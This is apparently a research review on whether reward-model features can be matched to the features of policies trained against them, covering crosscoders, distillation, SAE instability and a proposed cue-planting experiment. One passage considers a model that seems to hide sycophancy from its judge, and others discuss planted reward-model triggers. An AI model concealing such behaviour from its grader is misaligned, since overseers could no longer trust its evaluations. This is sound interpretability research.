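Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (not the Marks who led the hidden-objectives audit) came close to a direct comparison in their early experiments. They trained Pythia-70M to write positive film-review text, using DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier, as the grader. GPT-4 then described 50 features from the tuned model and 50 from the original. 21 of the tuned model's descriptions mentioned opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 of the original's.

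The researchers thought 13 was implausibly high for an untuned model and suspected that the film reviews used to collect activations had skewed the descriptions. They concluded they couldn't show that the model had internalized its reward. They compared the tuned model only with its untuned version, not with DistilBERT, which also has activations.

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, compared feedback predicted from a tuned model's activations with the true feedback. They rewarded small models for using positive words, with scores from VADER, a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4. They then used SAEs to encode pairs of sentences such as "That movie was great" and "That movie was okay", and took the distance between the two sets of activations as the estimated reward for "great". For negative words, they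 reversed the sign. They trained a linear probe to predict these estimates for other words.

The predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.093 with the true scores in Pythia-160M, and the correlations in the other two models were lower and not statistically significant. The probes got the sign right for 76–92% of words but made some odd errors. In GPT-Neo-125M, for example, the predicted score for "precious" was −0.81, while its true score was 2.7.

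Simpler probes classified the feedback with at least 99.8% accuracy on models trained with DPO to be either helpful and harmless or toxic. These probes only had to distinguish harmless text from harmful text, which an untuned language model can probably also do. Running the same probes on the untuned models would have shown how much of the accuracy came from the feedback.

Marks and colleagues also ablated the features that GPT-4 considered relevant to the VADER task. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in Pythia-160M and from 2.07 to 1.96 in Pythia-70M, and stayed at 1.43 in GPT-Neo. So the features had a modest effect on behavior in two of the three models. None of these tasks involved a reward model to compare with the policy.

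### A teacher as the grader

The closest existing work compares a policy's features with those of the neural network that grades it. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores every token. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, trained crosscoders on the student before distillation, the student after distillation, and the teacher, using one 1.5-billion-parameter student and three different teachers.

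An ordinary crosscoder can't show how distillation changed the student's use of a feature, because all three networks share one activation. Yu and colleagues therefore put the same student's hidden state h in both student slots and leave the teacher's hidden state h_T in its own. Before the cutoff that decides which features are active, the crosscoder computes

(W_before + W_after)·h + W_T·h_T + b.

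Replacing the original student with the distilled one on the same text changes only h, so any change in which features are active must come from the student. The researchers call this the *swap readout*.

The distilled student had no features of its own and acquired none of the teacher's. One teacher had 42 features that were mostly its own, and another had 30. On those features, the student's share of the total direction length was 0.19 both before and after distillation. Distillation only slightly changed how the student used shared features, and over 98% of its frequently used features changed their firing rate by less than 20%.

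Some of the larger changes brought the student closer to its teacher. Compared with the original student, a feature for "Wait" fired 35% less often in the student distilled from one teacher and 34% less often in that teacher. A feature for "maybe" and "perhaps" fired 42% more often in the distilled student and 52% more often in the teacher.

If reward models work the same way as teacher models, comparing a policy with its reward model would mostly reveal changes in how the policy uses features it already had, and a search for features found in only one of the two models would miss those changes. But a teacher can write answers, so the student can copy how often the teacher uses a feature. A reward model only reads answers, so it gives the policy no such example to copy.

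Ordinary crosscoders may also miss small changes. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that narrow fine-tuning introduces rare, weak features, which do little to reduce reconstruction error, so the crosscoder learns common shared features instead. They also train their version to reconstruct the difference between the two models' hidden states, using only features outside a set reserved for shared concepts. Across ten deliberately altered models, it found features that changed the trained behavior when amplified or suppressed. Yu and colleagues' student may therefore have new features that the figures don't show.

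### Tool use and one feature

*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compared a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools. Amplifying a single feature in the trained model raised its rate of choosing a correct tool by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts (95% confidence interval 48 to 82).

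The feature clearly affects tool use, but it is exclusive to the trained model because the researchers reserved part of the dictionary for that model and forced those features to have zero length in the original model. An ordinary crosscoder reached a similar gain of 70 points, but it needed 33 features.

Even before the researchers amplified anything, replacing the trained model's hidden states with the crosscoders' reconstructions raised its success rate from 19% to 50% on average. The same replacement raised the original model's rate from 0% to 6.8%, although that model had never been trained on tool use. Shportko and colleagues call this "capability spillover" and attribute it to directions that the two models share in the crosscoder. Reconstruction could also carry information between a reward model and a policy when the two are compared, which is another reason to subtract a single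 feature's contribution instead of replacing the whole hidden state.

### Inherited features

Reward-model and policy features could match at a high rate just because both models inherited them from the same base model. *SAEPO* (2026) reports that policies kept 94.3–97.1% of their base model's 1,000 most frequently active features after reinforcement learning.

Reward models can inherit preferences as well as concepts from their base language models. Christian and colleagues computed an implicit reward score from the differences between two language models' word probabilities, and found that it had the same value biases as the reward models built on those language models.

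Besides including the starting model in the crosscoder as a control, researchers could use a reward model and a policy from different families. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) shows that this is feasible by training a crosscoder on 100 million pairs of aligned tokens from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Models from different families would still share many features, because any model trained on web text needs to recognize common patterns such as lists.

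### Differences between dictionaries

Two SAEs trained on the same network also learn partly different features. Delisle and Tan cite an earlier finding that only about 30% of features recurred when researchers trained SAEs on Llama 3 8B from different random seeds. In their own experiments, the figure was between 44% and 68%. A reward-model feature with no match in the policy may therefore be missing only from the policy's SAE, not from the policy itself. If two SAEs on the same reward model share 60% of their features, a 55% match between the reward model and the policy is close to the most we could expect.

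Very large activations make the problem worse for the features that researchers care about most. In the middle layers of many language models, a few enormous values put 70–99.9% of the variance along one direction. Delisle and Tan found that SAEs trained from different seeds used different sets of features to reconstruct this direction. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features whose ablation most worsened the model's predictions had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

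The dominant direction can also create false matches. If two features each have a squared cosine of 0.7 with it and their remaining components are orthogonal, their cosine with each other is √0.7 × √0.7 = 0.7, which is just enough to count as shared.

Delisle and Tan address this by removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction. With this change, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred across seeds in the affected models. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced the direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, the base of many of the reward models studied so far, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen2.5 7B. They tested only language models, so the size of the problem in reward models is unknown.

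### Changed text or changed processing

A feature may become more active after training because the policy writes different text. If a trained policy writes twice as many lists, its list detector will fire about twice as often on its own answers, even if the detector hasn't changed. To separate changes in the text from changes in the detector, researchers can also run the starting model on the trained policy's answers.

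For a report in a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, a student trained Qwen2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions in which the user stated a wrong answer. The model was rewarded for correct answers and penalized for answers that a judge model found deferential. After training, the judge's deference score fell by 4.4 points out of 100, but the average activation along a sycophancy direction rose by 0.29. One might conclude that the model had become more sycophantic internally while hiding it from the judge.

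The student then had the original model read the trained model's answers, and the activation along the same direction was 0.32 higher than on the original model's own answers. The total change therefore splits into

0.29 = 0.32 (different text) − 0.03 (different processing).

Essentially all of the increase came from the wording of the answers, and it was small, about an eighth of the standard deviation across the original model's answers. A second training run showed the same rise in activation and fall in the judge's score, but the student reported this breakdown for only one run. The report covers one model and one task, so it is better as an illustration of the confound than as evidence about sycophancy.

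Running both networks on identical text removes the confound, but the result still depends on which tokens are compared. A policy that has learned to start more lists may process the bullets exactly as before. Any change would then appear earlier, at the point where the output becomes either a list or a paragraph. Yu and colleagues' results fit this. With two of their three teachers, the student's features changed most at words such as "Wait" and "So", where the output can turn in a new direction.

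### A decisive experiment

Two studies have traced a known bias from a reward to a policy's behavior. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) used a reward built from eight explicit features, including length. With this reward fixed during training, the policy's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) gave a reward model a preference for a certain kind of answer when a document contained a trigger. On two datasets, this bias measured 0.48 and 0.53 in the reward model but only about 0.08 and 0.12 in the policy. Neither study matched features between the reward model and the policy, but a similar design could.

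1. **Plant the cue.** Train two reward models from the same language model on the same comparisons, and add pairs that favor the cue to only one of the two datasets. Few pairs may be enough, as in Zhang and colleagues' list experiment. Matched answers would confirm that only one reward model favors the cue.
2. **Train the policies.** Train several policies against each reward model, with the same starting model, prompts and KL penalty. The starting model should already produce the cue occasionally. The planted preference should be strong, because the policy may pick up only a fraction of it.
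3. **Compare features on identical text.** Have the starting model, the policies and the reward models all read the same matched answers. Look for a feature that responds to the cue in the biased reward model and that the policies trained against it use differently from both the starting model and the control policies. Repeat this with several dictionaries.
4. **Ablate the match in each network.** In the reward model, measure the score gap between answers with and without the cue. In the policy, measure how often it produces the cue.

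The ablations have four possible results.

| Reward for the cue falls | Policy produces the cue less | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The matched feature contributes to both the reward and the behavior |
| Yes | No | The policy produces the cue through other features |
| No | Yes | The reward model rewards the cue through other features |
| No | No | Both networks merely detect the cue |

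An effect should count only if it is clearly larger than the effect of ablating equally active random features. The policy should also keep its other abilities, since a damaged policy might write fewer lists because it writes worse answers.

The second result is quite likely, because a crosscoder will tend to pair the list detectors in the reward model and the policy and miss the feature that makes the policy *start* a list. That feature acts before the first bullet appears, so the search should include the tokens just before the cue.

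Even if both ablations work, they don't show that the reward-model feature caused the policy's habit. To test that, researchers could ablate the feature in the biased reward model and train new policies on the edited model's scores. If these policies don't learn to use the cue, but policies trained with a random feature ablated do, the reward-model feature was responsible.

A further test, similar to Beigi and colleagues' changes of grader, would be to continue training the policies against a reward model that favors a different cue. If a feature represents what the grader rewards, it should stay active and start to promote the new cue.
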